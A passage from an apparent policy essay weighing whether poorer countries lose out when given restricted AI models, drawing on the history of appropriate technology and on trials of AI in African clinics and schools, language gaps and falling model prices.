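Some developers already work at or above the third step of Lall's ladder. Sarvam-1, released by India's Sarvam AI in 2024, has 2 billion parameters and covers ten Indian languages and English. The company trained it from scratch in five days on 1,024 Nvidia chips at an Indian data center. That is about 123,000 chip-hours, or roughly $250,000 at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, though salaries, data and failed experiments would add a good deal. On a general-knowledge quiz in Indian languages, Sarvam-1 scored 86 percent, compared with 61 percent for a Meta model with four times as many parameters.

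InkubaLM is smaller, with 0.4 billion parameters, which take up about 0.2 gigabytes at four bits each. Its developer, Lelapa AI, is based in South Africa, an upper-middle-income country. But three of the model's five languages, Swahili, Hausa and Yoruba, are spoken mostly in poorer countries. InkubaLM did better than many larger models at judging whether a text was positive or negative, and about as well as some of them at translation and answering questions.

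Neither result is much evidence about clinical reasoning, but they show that a local team can beat a much larger general model in languages that big companies have neglected. A big company can erase that lead by training on more Indian or African text, so the engineers' experience may prove more valuable than the model.

### The case for putting adoption first

Many governments can't easily pay for even the cheaper kinds of control. According to DT Next's *Two speed AI*, wages and debt service take up to 80 percent of public spending in many developing economies. In a November 2026 publication from the Center for Global Development, Grigorian objects to costly AI industrial policies because of public debt. Grigorian adds that governments often measure the full cost of such policies poorly, and would do better to improve governance and create conditions for businesses to use AI productively.

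The costs are easy to overlook because a tax break reduces revenue instead of appearing in the budget as a subsidy would, and a loan guarantee costs nothing until the borrower defaults. The World Bank describes a tax holiday for foreign cloud and data-center companies that lasts until 2047, and warns that countries may undercut one another to attract such investment. Such incentives come close to the mistake UNCTAD criticized in 1976, because the public takes on the risk while a foreign company keeps the technology and much of the profit.

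Waiting to adopt AI also has drawbacks. Fortune (2026) reports that analysts at the rating agency Moody's think governments with strained finances may have to choose between taking on more fiscal risk now and joining in AI's growth later. Grigorian also writes in the title that developing countries "can't afford to sit it out either". But adoption can create the dependence that supporters of control fear. According to the Center for Global Development's *Helping LMICs Buy, Build, and Stimulate Quality AI Products and Services*, poorer countries' technology purchases already suffered from failed projects and costly lock-in to one vendor before AI.

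The two sides disagree more about data centers and national champions than about the ministry's contract. The ministry could adopt the foreign model now, keep its records in a format that other software can read, and store a small open-weight model as a fallback. None of this needs a new data center. The ministry would still be far from self-sufficient, but Woodward and Rogoyski ask only that countries "arrange never to be helpless".

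They would still judge the result differently. Grigorian would count it a success if businesses and public services were using AI productively without a dangerous rise in public debt, whoever owned the model. Woodward and Rogoyski would judge it by whether the clinics could keep working if the foreign model suddenly became unavailable. UNCTAD, in the older dependency tradition, would have counted the project a failure if the ministry's programmers still could not adapt a model without foreign help after ten years, even if patients were getting good care and the fallback worked.

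## Whether appropriate technology served the people it was made for

Nobody knows yet what ten years with a simplified foreign AI model would do for the health ministry. But outsiders have designed simpler technology for poorer countries since the 1960s, and people have used some of it long enough to judge the results. By the early 1980s, more than 1,000 organizations were following Schumacher's principles, according to Real Life's *Appropriate Measures*.

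One of the first projects by Schumacher's group helped Zambian egg producers, who needed about a million cartons a year. The smallest machine on the market had to make a million a month to cover its costs, so the group designed one that made far fewer at a reasonable price. This project started from a problem that local businesses already had. In many others, Real Life notes, people from richer countries designed things for poor communities without involving them.

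### The treadle pump

The best-selling device of this kind is an irrigation pump for farmers who can't afford a diesel engine. The farmer stands on two levers and walks on the spot, which drives two pistons that suck water from a shallow well. It delivers roughly a litre a second from about three metres down, enough for about half an acre in the dry season.

Accounts of the treadle pump's origin differ. The Los Angeles Times' *Pump Brings Water Revolution to Bangladesh* (1995) credits a Bangladeshi farmer, Narendra Nath Deb, while Engineering for Change's *iDE Treadle Pump* (2017) credits a team working with a charity in northwest Bangladesh. Either way, the pump came from the region where people first used it. In the mid-1980s International Development Enterprises (IDE), an American nonprofit founded by Paul Polak, began marketing a modified version through local workshops, dealers and well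 drillers. Post Carbon Institute's *The power of a radically affordable irrigation pump* counts 84 manufacturers in Bangladesh. In an interview that Bellemare quotes, Polak recalled that one or two Mennonites involved with an earlier pump had thought it immoral to sell things to poor people.

The pump was sold, so farmers could refuse it, and in 1994 alone 200,000 Bangladeshi farmers bought one. Shamsuddin Ahmed, who farmed a third of an acre, told the Los Angeles Times that he used to pay 1,500 taka a season for water from other people's wells. His pump cost 1,200 taka, about $30, and his land then fed his family of six for at least six months of the year instead of three.

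Shah, Alam and colleagues, in *Pedaling out of Poverty* (2000), reviewed studies from Bangladesh, eastern India and Nepal. They estimated that the pump raised a household's net income by $50 to $500 a year, most often about $100, and paid for itself within a year. Even the less enterprising users earned the equivalent of 1.5 to 2.5 times the market wage for their extra work.

These figures need some discounting. IDE supported the study, and Polak commented on it. Nobody assigned the pumps at random, and the first buyers tended to be less poor than the farmers the pump was meant for, so some might have prospered without it. Sales also overstate the number of users. Polak (2010), in *The Death of Appropriate Technology I*, reported more than 2.5 million sold at $25 each, including the well, but the flimsiest version lasts only a year or two, so some farmers probably bought several. Still, so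 many poor people probably would not have kept buying the pump if it did nothing for them.

Farmers did not always want what the designers thought best. Shah and colleagues found that first-time buyers in Bangladesh cared a great deal about price and hardly at all about quality. A farmer with $12 to spare can't buy a pump that lasts seven years, even if it is a good bargain. Shah and colleagues urged IDE to reconsider offering only one expensive, well-made pump in India.

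An older hand pump did less for its users. Stephen Biggs and Jon Griffith describe it in a case study in Stewart's *Macro-Policies for Appropriate Technology in Developing Countries* (1987). By 1975 farmers in Bangladesh had begun to irrigate with ordinary drinking-water pumps. Village mechanics could install one in a day, owners did their own repairs with parts from the weekly market, and a family in trouble could dig the pump up and sell it. But an acre of winter rice took about 160 days of pumping. At market wages, the hand pump cost more than two and a half times as much to run per acre as a diesel one, so it made sense only for people who could not find paid work. This comes close to Emmanuel's complaint that such technology fits people's poverty, although the pump still left those families better off.

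### Small sugar mills

Large sugar mills boil cane juice in a vacuum, which lowers the boiling point so that less of the sugar turns into a form that won't crystallize. The equipment is expensive and works best on a large scale. Small mills boil the juice in open pans, as all mills did until the nineteenth century. In northern India, large mills got about 9.5 tons of sugar from 100 tons of cane, while small ones got 7.2 tons. Between 1978 and 1982, Indian engineers, notably M. K. Garg, raised the small mills' yield to 8.1 tons.

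Raphael Kaplinsky, in another chapter of Stewart's collection, calculated what would have happened if these improved small mills had made all of each country's sugar in 1980–81:

| Small mills compared with large ones | India | Kenya |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | about 3 times as many | almost 6 times as many |
| Investment | 70% | 27% |
| Land for cane | about 15% more | about 15% more |
| Number of mills | 8 times as many | 31 times as many |

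Small mills nevertheless made only 1.7 percent of Kenya's sugar, compared with around 30 percent of India's. Quality doesn't explain Kenya's low share, because shoppers there paid the same for both kinds of sugar. The choice between large and small mills lay mainly with the government and foreign lenders. At Mumias, the largest mill, the government was to hold 71 percent of the shares and Britain's Commonwealth Development Corporation 17 percent, according to IDE-JETRO's *Mumias Sugar (MSC)*. Many senior officials owned cane land that the large mills farmed for them. The state also let its large mills run at a loss, while small ones had to earn enough to replace their equipment.

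Kaplinsky's conclusion is open to dispute. At the official sugar price, the improved small mills only just covered their costs. The economist David Forsyth had favoured the large mills in an earlier study, though that was before Garg's improvements. The extra jobs were also worse. Workers in India's small mills did twelve-hour shifts all season with no regular day off, while those in large mills had shorter shifts, a six-day week and much better pay.

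The large mills were not a safe choice either. The Standard's *Nzoia Sugar roars back after seven-month factory upgrade* reports that one of them had no money for proper maintenance for nearly a decade and was not operating when a private company took over its management in May 2025.

India's small mills were exempt from a rule that made established large mills sell 65 percent of their output to the government at less than half the wholesale price. Kaplinsky thinks this protection gave the small mills time to improve, though it lasted longer than it should have. This is the only case here in which restricting the stronger technology may have helped the weaker one develop, but India's own government imposed the restriction and could lift it.

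### Two pumps for village water

The PlayPump was a children's roundabout that pumped water into a raised tank as it spun. Ronnie Stuiver, a South African driller, invented it, and Trevor Field, who had worked in advertising, turned it into a product. Advertisements on the tank were supposed to pay for maintenance. In 2006 the US government and American foundations pledged $16.4 million toward a plan to install 4,000 PlayPumps in Africa by 2010.

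The plan was for each pump to serve 2,500 people, who would need 37,500 litres a day at 15 litres each, a common minimum in emergencies. The pump delivered about 1,400 litres an hour, so children would have had to play on it for almost 27 hours a day, as Andrew Chambers pointed out in the Guardian in 2009. It also cost about $14,000, as much as several ordinary hand pumps.

Amy Costello, a reporter who made an admiring film about the PlayPump for American television in 2005, later returned to Mozambique. She found pumps that had been out of order for months. Villagers could not repair them and had to wait for a crew. She also found women pushing the roundabout themselves when there were no children to do it. In 2010 the Case Foundation, one of the main donors, publicly admitted that the plan had fallen short.

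The Zimbabwe bush pump is a simple device that Tommy Murgatroyd, a government water officer, designed in 1933. Peter Morgan and other engineers in Zimbabwe revised it for decades, and the government made it the national standard. Marianne de Laet and Annemarie Mol described it in *The Zimbabwe Bush Pump* (2000). Morgan did not patent the pump, a Harare company manufactured it, and villagers helped drill the wells and then looked after them. Some pumps kept working with missing bolts or improvised parts.

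De Laet and Mol openly admired the pump, and they didn't measure its effect on health or compare it with other pumps. The pump is simple enough for villagers to fix a worn seal, but they still need someone to make the steel pipes. When Zimbabwe's economy collapsed in the 2000s, many rural pumps stopped working for lack of parts and maintenance.

### Stoves and laptops

Smoke from open cooking fires damages the lungs, mostly those of women and small children. *Up in Smoke* (Hanna, Duflo and Greenstone, 2016) tested a mud stove that had a chimney and had performed well in the laboratory. Gram Vikas, an Indian charity, offered the stove to about 2,600 households in Odisha, in eastern India. A lottery decided who got one first, and the researchers followed the households for up to four years.

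People with the new stove breathed in less smoke in the first year, but the difference then disappeared, which a twelve-month evaluation would have missed. Their lungs were no healthier and they burned as much fuel as before. Many households used the stove irregularly or incorrectly and did not maintain it. Families had paid only a small part of the cost, so accepting a stove was weak evidence that they wanted it.

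One Laptop per Child, which grew out of the MIT Media Lab, relied on a cheap, sturdy computer costing about $200. The government of Peru, an upper-middle-income country, chose the laptop for the schools and was one of the project's largest customers. Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues (2017), in *Technology and Child Development*, studied 318 rural primary schools, some chosen at random to receive laptops. The programme raised the number of computers per pupil from 0.12 to 1.18. After fifteen months the pupils were no better at mathematics or reading, though there was weaker evidence of a gain in general cognitive skills.

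Fifteen months may have been too short to show benefits, so Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2025), in *Laptops in the Long Run*, followed 531 schools over ten years. They found no significant effect on test scores, secondary school completion or university enrolment, and did not confirm the earlier hint of better cognitive skills. Pupils did get better at using the laptops. *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru* (Cueto and colleagues, 2026) rules out an average gain of more than 0.05 standard deviations in second-grade scores, which would move a middling pupil up about two places in a class of 100. The comparison schools later got some laptops too, but the results were the same for the earlier years, when the difference in laptop access was larger.

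Many teachers did not get the 40 hours of training they were supposed to receive, and the programme had no significant effect on their digital skills. They used the laptops in class only a little more than teachers elsewhere did. *LLMersion* (2026), which proposes AI software for learning languages at home, blames the software instead, because nothing that ran on those machines could converse with a child or correct a sentence. That conclusion favours the paper's own proposal, but it may be partly right. Better software might have taught some children at home, where they did use the laptops, but it would not have helped much in classrooms where the laptops were not used.

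Uruguay, a high-income country, has run its own version of the laptop programme since 2007. Improving English teaching has become one of its main goals, according to *Large scale study of primary school student performance* (2025). A laptop programme can therefore last if a country keeps finding new uses for it, though the programme's survival doesn't show whether Uruguayan children learned more because of the laptops.

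### Why the movement declined

Polak wrote in 2010 that the appropriate technology movement had died about ten years earlier because "well-intentioned tinkerers" led it instead of entrepreneurs who designed for a market. He once met a young engineer who was designing a combined plough, cultivator and cart for African farmers but had no idea what it would cost. Tool carriers of this kind turned out to be far too expensive for small farmers, and the project wasted millions of dollars. As far as Polak knew, only a handful of the movement's tools had reached more than 10,000 people who needed them.

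The treadle pump is Polak's best evidence, and the stoves also support his view, since the people who got them didn't value them much. The PlayPump fits less neatly. It had a business plan and an advertising man in charge, but its customers were donors, not the people who fetched the water. The bush pump counts against Polak, because government engineers designed it and kept modifying it for half a century, and public programmes brought it to villages. Even the treadle pump did not succeed through the market alone. WSP (2000), a case study from the Water and Sanitation Program, calls effective marketing the key to the pump's spread, and a nonprofit organized much of that marketing.

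Stewart saw national policy as the main obstacle. The movement promoted one project at a time, while governments influenced thousands of other decisions through prices, credit and licences, usually in favour of large-scale methods. Aid agencies also favoured large projects because they could spend a budget faster on one big project than on a hundred small ones, and audit it more easily. Someone in Bangladesh developed an irrigation pump that used bamboo instead of steel, so villagers could make all of it themselves, but most aid agencies could not support it because they needed a formal organization to deal with.

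Kenya's sugar industry supports this explanation best, followed by Bangladesh's hand pumps, because the government taxed the steel pipe they used and subsidized the diesel pumps they competed with. Appropriate Technology International, one of the movement's organizations, funded Stewart's research, and blaming governments was more comfortable for it than blaming the products. Unfavorable policy can't explain what happened to the stoves, because India's government had promoted them for years.

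Kaplinsky (2011), in *"Bottom of the Pyramid Innovation" and Pro-Poor Growth*, partly agrees with Polak about the movement's products. Many used more labour and more capital than the methods they were meant to replace, and city people looked down on them. But Kaplinsky thinks firms in China and India have since taken over much of its work because they can make money from it. In Cameroon a Chinese motorcycle costs a third as much as a Japanese one. It needs more repairs, but school-leavers can afford it and have set up as taxi drivers. Chinese batteries cost a third as much as Western brands and last half as long, so an hour of use costs a third less.

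This explanation is better at showing why poor customers may not have missed the movement than why it declined. According to Kaplinsky, the movement's growth stalled after the early 1980s, before cheap Chinese goods had reached most African markets. None of the older cases here directly supports the explanation. The treadle pump's later history fits it somewhat, since Engineering for Change now lists IDE's pump as discontinued and says IDE has turned to newer technologies such as solar pumps.

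All these judgements rest on a record that covers charities' failures more fully than companies'. When a charity's project fails, the charity has to answer to donors, evaluators write up the failure, and sometimes a film crew records it. A company usually just stops selling a product that fails. Kaplinsky's examples in 2011 included the Tata Nano, an Indian car priced at less than $2,500. It sold badly, and Tata stopped making it in 2018, but people who argue that business serves the poor better than charity seldom mention it. Successful sellers also have every reason to advertise, while few people have heard of the Zambian egg-carton machine. Polak was promoting his own organization's approach when he declared the movement dead.

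The evidence is also uneven in quality. Researchers tested the stoves and the laptops in randomized trials and found that they failed, whereas the case for the treadle pump rests on sales and surveys of its buyers. The laptops would have looked successful by that standard, since almost every pupil in the chosen schools had one by the end of 2009.

### What separated success from failure

The clearest difference between these cases is whether users could refuse the technology. Farmers who disliked the treadle pump didn't have to buy it. Peruvian teachers could not send the laptops back, and the villagers in Mozambique had not asked for a roundabout pump. All they could do was stop using what they had been given, and the funders took years to find out. The bush pump suggests that payment isn't the only way to give users this power, but a programme that charges nothing needs some other way to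 find out quickly that people don't want what it provides.

The power to refuse a technology protects its buyers but not the other people it affects. The International Rice Research Institute designed a small threshing machine that local workshops made and farmers in the Philippines and Thailand bought eagerly. It seemed a model of appropriate technology, but it replaced between a quarter and a third of the labour needed after the harvest. Bart Duff, writing in Stewart's collection, found that this did little harm in Thailand, where wages were rising. In the Philippines wages were falling, and the lost work had gone mainly to landless labourers, who were among the poorest people there and had no say in whether farmers bought the machine.

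Local repair mattered nearly as much. The pumps that lasted were those a village mechanic or the owner could mend with parts from nearby. Repair depended on supply as well as design, since even the bush pump failed when the parts ran out. Being easy to repair was also not enough. The mud stove was simple and local too, but households that didn't value it had no reason to maintain it.

The more successful designs also changed after people had used them. IDE modified the treadle pump, which manufacturers sold in several grades; Garg spent years improving the open-pan mill; and the bush pump went through several versions. The PlayPump's backers, by contrast, planned to install thousands before finding out how the early ones were working.

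Some users could also move on to something better. A family could sell its treadle pump and put the money toward a diesel one. It is unclear how many families did this, but no supplier tried to prevent it. Peru's laptops did less to help pupils move on. Pupils became better at using that particular machine, but it had little effect on their skill with ordinary computers and none on their internet skills.

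### What this means for a restricted AI model

The health ministry would be choosing the model for its nurses, much as Peru's government chose the laptops for its teachers. It could restore some of the nurses' power to refuse the model by letting clinics opt out, and by keeping the right to end the contract if nurses stop using it. Judging by the Odisha stoves, the ministry should check how many nurses still use the model in the second and third years, because the number of clinics connected is a very poor measure of use.

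Users' refusal is a weaker check on medical AI than on pumps. A farmer can see how much water a pump delivers, but a nurse may not notice that a confident answer is wrong, just as a cook can't see what smoke is doing to her lungs. Nurses might keep using a poor model because it saves time, or drop a good one because it is slow. The ministry therefore needs independent tests of the model's answers as well as records of who uses it.

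The lesson about repair applies to AI almost unchanged. If a hosted model failed, the ministry would have to wait for the company to fix it, as the Mozambican villagers waited for the repair crew. An open-weight model is more like the bush pump, and like the pump it would need skilled people and a supply of equipment to keep it running. Revising software is easier than rebuilding thousands of stoves, so a supplier has less excuse for ignoring what the nurses report.

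The lesson about price doesn't apply well to restricted AI. A Chinese motorcycle is cheap partly because it is less durable, and a taxi driver can sensibly accept that for a lower price. But removing the coding abilities from a finished model may not save the ministry any money.

The successes of appropriate technology do not support restriction either. Farmers bought treadle pumps because they could not afford diesel pumps, and dealers would have sold them a diesel pump as soon as they could pay for it. The ministry's programmers would not be able to buy unrestricted AI even if they had the money.

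## How much users lose with a weaker model

How much the health ministry loses depends on how much better the full model would be at the work its staff do. An ideal experiment would give some clinics the full model and others the restricted one, and compare how their patients fared. Nobody seems to have run such a trial in a poorer country. Researchers have mostly compared AI with no AI. Those studies can show whether a weak model is worth having, but not how much the ministry loses by going without a strong one.

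### What the field trials measured

Kenya's clinical officers have a three-year diploma and do much of the work that doctors do in richer countries. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 103 of them at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi in the private Penda Health network. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to use an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which read their notes during each visit and warned them of possible mistakes. The other 51 worked without it. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of the patients whose officer had the assistant and 2.0 percent of the others.

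After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated that the assistant prevented about five failures per 1,000 patients, but the data were consistent with anything from 13 failures prevented to one caused. Officers with the assistant wrote better notes and treatment plans. Experts approved 92 percent of the 1,000 serious warnings they reviewed, but officers fully followed only a fifth of those warnings and ignored almost a quarter. A stronger model would not have led officers to follow more warnings unless it was also more convincing.

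The main measure also left little room for improvement, because only about 20 patients in 1,000 had a treatment failure without the assistant. A rural public clinic might gain more than Penda, which already audits its officers' work and gives them regular feedback.

An earlier study in the same network, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), was more encouraging. According to Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here*, it covered nearly 40,000 visits and found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. OpenAI, which supplied the model, published the study jointly with Penda. The two studies' results are compatible, since many patients recover from a minor illness even if the officer makes a mistake.

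The results from schools are more encouraging. De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (*From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, 2025) tested an AI English tutor in nine public secondary schools in Benin City, Nigeria. Over six weeks in 2024, pupils could attend twelve 90-minute sessions after school, where they worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4. Their English scores rose by about 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of a class of 100 up about nine places. On the full test, which also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI, they gained 0.31 standard deviations.

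But the comparison group got no extra lessons, so the gain reflects up to 18 hours of supervised study as well as the AI. Many pupils also missed the final test. Of the 657 pupils with a place in the programme, 64 percent took the test, compared with 50 percent of the 671 without a place. The gain remained after the researchers corrected for this, but it fell by half when they left out the largest school.

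An AI tutor's instructions may matter as much as the model. De Simone and colleagues wrote prompts that told Copilot to help pupils work out answers instead of supplying them. They cite a trial in Türkiye, an upper-middle-income country, where pupils who relied too heavily on a chatbot learned less, while prompts designed to protect learning gave better results. In Ghana, an hour a week with a maths tutor on a messaging app raised scores by 0.36 standard deviations.

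Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, recruited 640 owners of small firms in Kenya and gave a random group an AI adviser built on GPT-4. The journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no clear effect on average revenue or profit. Owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10 percent worse with the adviser, while those whose businesses had been doing well may have gained more than 15 percent. Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they chose to follow different parts of it.

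GPT-4 dates from 2023 and GPT-4o from 2024, and OpenAI has since released several stronger generations. A restricted model supplied today could well be better than either. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the frontier. The trials are therefore fair evidence that a model well below the frontier can help pupils learn, and weaker evidence that it can help patients. The ministry can't learn from them how much more a 2026 frontier model would help.

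### What a stronger model adds

The best direct comparisons come from office work. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) randomly gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers one of 13 models or none. Any model raised their basic earnings per minute by 81 percent, because they finished sooner. The choice of model mattered much less, as each year of model progress cut task time by about 8 percent, or roughly two minutes off a 25-minute task.

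Experts graded the quality of work done with AI 0.6 points higher on a seven-point scale, but newer models didn't raise the grades further, even though their output without human help kept improving. Merali attributes this to people stopping once the work seems good enough. If nurses do the same, a better model may give them faster answers without changing much of what they do for patients.

There is some evidence against this. In an earlier paper with the same main title, Merali (2024) gave 300 professional translators models of different sizes. Ten times as much training computation made them 12.3 percent faster and raised their grades by 0.18 standard deviations. The gains were four times larger for less skilled translators. If the same pattern holds in medicine, a nurse with little training would lose more from a weak model than a specialist would.

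The weakest of the Kenyan entrepreneurs did worse with AI, which seems to contradict this, but their work differs from translation. A translator can hand in most of what the model writes, while a shopkeeper has to judge which advice suits the shop. A nurse can copy a correct dose from the screen, but she also has to judge whether a worrying suggestion fits the child she is treating.

None of Merali's participants worked in a clinic, and they earned far more than most workers in poorer countries. They also worked mostly in languages that models handle well, or on tasks where language was not the obstacle.

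### Why language widens the gap

The choice of model may matter a great deal to a nurse who works in Hausa, which tens of millions of people speak in northern Nigeria and the Sahel. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) compared five small models that can run on a clinic's own computer with a frontier model from Google's Gemini line. Each model was asked twelve questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis, in both English and Hausa. Two Hausa speakers scored the answers against Nigeria's national guidelines, giving 2 for a correct answer, 1 for partial, 0 for useless and −1 for harmful.

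| Average score | English | Hausa |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | 2.00 | 1.75 |
| Five small models | 1.57 | −0.03 |
| Difference | 0.43 | 1.78 |

The small models were somewhat worse than the frontier model in English, and the gap was four times as large in Hausa. One small model answered some Hausa questions in Swahili, an unrelated language. Raters first classed 38 percent of the small models' Hausa answers as harmful, but they disagreed about whether gibberish in an emergency counts as harm. The figure fell to 25 percent after the researchers set a rule for such cases. The frontier model gave no harmful answers in either language.

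The test was small, with 128 answers in all. Four of the five small models dated from 2024, so the gap reflects their age as well as their size, and newer small models may do better. Even so, a difference this large should worry a ministry that has seen only its supplier's English results.

Frontier models have largely closed the gap with English in the bigger African languages. *HealMed* (2026) tested recent models on medical questions. On three of its question sets, Gemini 3 Flash scored one to three points lower in Swahili than in English, and three to eight points lower in Zulu. GPT-5.4 lost more on the hardest of these sets, scoring 73 in English and 63 in Zulu. The loss also varies with the task. In *Afri-MCQA* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 2.4 points when it answered questions about African culture in local languages instead of English, but more than ten points on each of two general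 tests.

The amount of text available online in a language seems to explain part of this. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) found that older models came close to their English results in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic when identifying a text's topic. Translation was harder because a model has to write the language as well as understand it.

Language also affects the cost. *The African Language Tax* (2026) counted how many tokens different models need for the same text. With one of OpenAI's systems for splitting text into tokens, Hausa takes about 1.4 times as many as English, and Amharic takes 7.4 times as many. If a nurse's questions cost $250 a year in English, they would cost about $1,840 in Amharic at the same price per token. With the system in Google's Gemma 4, Amharic takes only 2.5 times as many tokens as English, so a cheaper model can also be better designed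 for a particular script.

### When local adaptation beats raw ability

Other local models besides Sarvam-1 and InkubaLM have beaten larger ones in neglected languages. *Sunflower* (Akera, Ouma and colleagues, 2025) describes two models that Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organization, built for Uganda's languages. The team started from Qwen 3, a Chinese open-weight model, and added text from scanned books, radio recordings and other sources that a web search would miss. The larger model translated 24 of 31 Ugandan languages better than any rival the team tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o.

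In one example, somebody asks in Acholi how to apply for a passport. The smaller Sunflower model explains where to go, while ChatGPT takes it as a question about the distance between two towns. Extra reasoning ability is of little use if the model has misunderstood the question. It would also be of little use to a farmer who describes a crop disease aloud to a phone that can't recognize her language.

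Local medical knowledge can also improve a small model. HelpMum, a Nigerian organization, trained an open model on more than 36,000 questions and answers about pregnancy and childbirth. *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare*, by Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues at HelpMum (2026), reports that the model's overall score rose by 4.9 percent, critical problems fell by half, and clinicians preferred it to the original in 78 percent of cases. The study compared the trained model with the original, so a frontier model might still have beaten both.

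Such training does not always help, and Ajibade and colleagues warn that poor data can make a model worse. The two medically trained models in the Hausa test did no better than general ones of similar size, perhaps because their medical training was in English. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) found that models adapted to African languages were worse language tutors than the original models. Their extra training had included code and mathematics, while the task was to teach African languages to English speakers.

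The ministry often doesn't need a special model to follow local guidelines. Penda used standing instructions to align GPT-4o with Kenya's national treatment guidelines, and the Nigerian tutors used prompts with familiar names and customs. A supplier can adapt its strongest model in the same way, so the ministry should be wary of any claim that it must accept a weaker model to get one that follows its rules.

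Offline use is a better reason to accept a smaller model. Take the earlier invented figures, in which clinics treat 50 percent of patients correctly without AI, 70 percent with the restricted model and 76 percent with the full one. Suppose the restricted model runs on the clinic's own device, while the full one needs a connection that works for a share *a* of the patients. The full model then gives

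50 + 26a

percent correct treatment. This exceeds 70 only if *a* is above 0.77, so a clinic that is offline for a third of its patients would do better with the small model. If the clinic has both, it reaches 70 + 6a, which is at least as good as either alone. But none of this helps a clinic where staff work in Hausa and the small model is no better than no model.

### When adaptation isn't enough

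Rare diseases are hard for a small model because it may have little knowledge of them to adapt. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, heard an unusual whoosh while examining an infant. She credits Penda's assistant with helping her catch a heart defect that she would have missed on any other day, and a specialist confirmed the defect. Nobody knows whether a weaker model would also have helped her catch it.

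Average results can hide cases like this. Suppose a serious condition affects one patient in 2,000, and a strong model catches 80 percent of cases while a weak one catches 40 percent. A trial the size of Penda's would include about five such patients, and the strong model would catch two more of them. Statisticians could not distinguish that difference from chance, but across 10 million clinic visits it would mean 2,000 more diagnoses. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

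Software work is different because small mistakes add up. If an agent needs 100 correct steps to move the ministry's patient records to a new system and gets each step right 99 percent of the time, it finishes without an error 37 percent of the time. A weaker model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time does so only 0.6 percent of the time. Real agents catch some of their own mistakes, so the difference would be smaller in practice, but it would still be much larger than the four-point difference on a single step.

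Merali's 2025 experiment offers limited evidence on how much users lose with a weaker model. AI raised total earnings by $1.58 a minute on analytical tasks, but by only $0.34 a minute on tasks that required tools such as spreadsheets and email. Participants had to use a simple chatbot, and Merali warns that the results may understate what the models can do as agents. The ministry's programmers want an agent that works directly in the records system, so they probably lose much more from the restriction than these office workers would have.

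Similarly, local data would help research at the national tuberculosis laboratory, but the national guidelines won't explain a pattern of drug resistance that no guideline covers yet. Local data would also help with cyber defence, but it isn't enough when the attacker may have a better model.

### Price gaps and restrictions over time

A weaker model costs the ministry less in the long run if it can soon buy a better one. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a September publication from the research group Epoch AI, estimate that the cost of reaching a given test score falls 13-fold a year. If a task costs $1 now, the cost after *t* years is

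P(t) = 1 / 13^t

dollars, which comes to 28 cents after six months and 8 cents after a year.

The rate is not constant. Roodman and Bye find that prices fall fastest just after a new ability appears, at 75-fold a year, and slow to 4.7-fold after two years. Their tests also cover mathematics, science and games, not clinics. The slower rate makes a useful cautious estimate:

| Time from now | Cost if it falls 13-fold a year | Cost if it falls 4.7-fold a year | If the supplier restricts the ability |
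|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $1.00 | $1.00 | Not for sale |
| 6 months | $0.28 | $0.46 | Not for sale |
| 1 year | $0.08 | $0.21 | Not for sale |
| 2 years | $0.006 | $0.05 | Not for sale |

Penda's assistant cost 4 cents per patient. If the ministry could also spend 4 cents per patient, a $1 consultation would come within its budget in about 15 months at the faster rate of price decline and 25 months at the slower one. The extra tokens needed for Amharic would add about nine months at the faster rate.

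Competition and better engineering lower these prices even if nobody decides that poorer countries deserve the technology. But a restricted ability will remain unavailable, even if the supplier's costs fall to almost nothing, until the supplier or a government changes its mind or the ministry finds a rival that sells something similar.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the cost of running frontier models has been rising 3- to 18-fold a year, even as the cost of any fixed level of ability falls.

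A ministry that can spend only 4 cents on most consultations can still spend more on a few. If nurses used the 4-cent model for 99 patients in 100 and the $1 model for the other one, the average cost would rise only to about 5 cents. Under a restriction, the ministry couldn't use the $1 model for any patient.

### Why a constant lag can still matter

If the supplier lifted each restriction after a year, the ministry would always have last year's best model. For much of medicine, the delay would matter less and less. Once a model reliably gives the right malaria treatment, for example, a newer one can't give the nurse a better answer.

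Competition is different because the result also depends on the competitor's model. A small software firm in Nairobi might bid for the same contract as a firm in London. If its model is always a year older, Merali's estimate implies that its staff will take about 9 percent longer on the same work. Both firms get faster every year, but the gap remains. The Nairobi firm can still win because of lower wages or local knowledge, as it may do now, but the lag offsets part of that advantage.

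Users with a weaker model may lose even more in negotiation. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) set up a market in which AI agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 of the company's employees. In two of the four rounds, each person's agent ran on either Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, or the much smaller Haiku 4.5, chosen at random. For the same item, Opus agents got $2.68 more when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. The average price was about $20, so a buyer with the weaker model overpaid by roughly 12 percent.

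This result comes from colleagues trading used goods in a San Francisco office, and it may not apply to a government buying medicines. But if the percentage were even half as large for a ministry that spends $50 million a year on drugs, a weaker negotiating agent would cost it $3 million a year. The ministry might not notice the loss. Anthropic's employees rated their deals as equally fair whichever model had represented them.

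## What tied aid cost, and where AI supply repeats its terms

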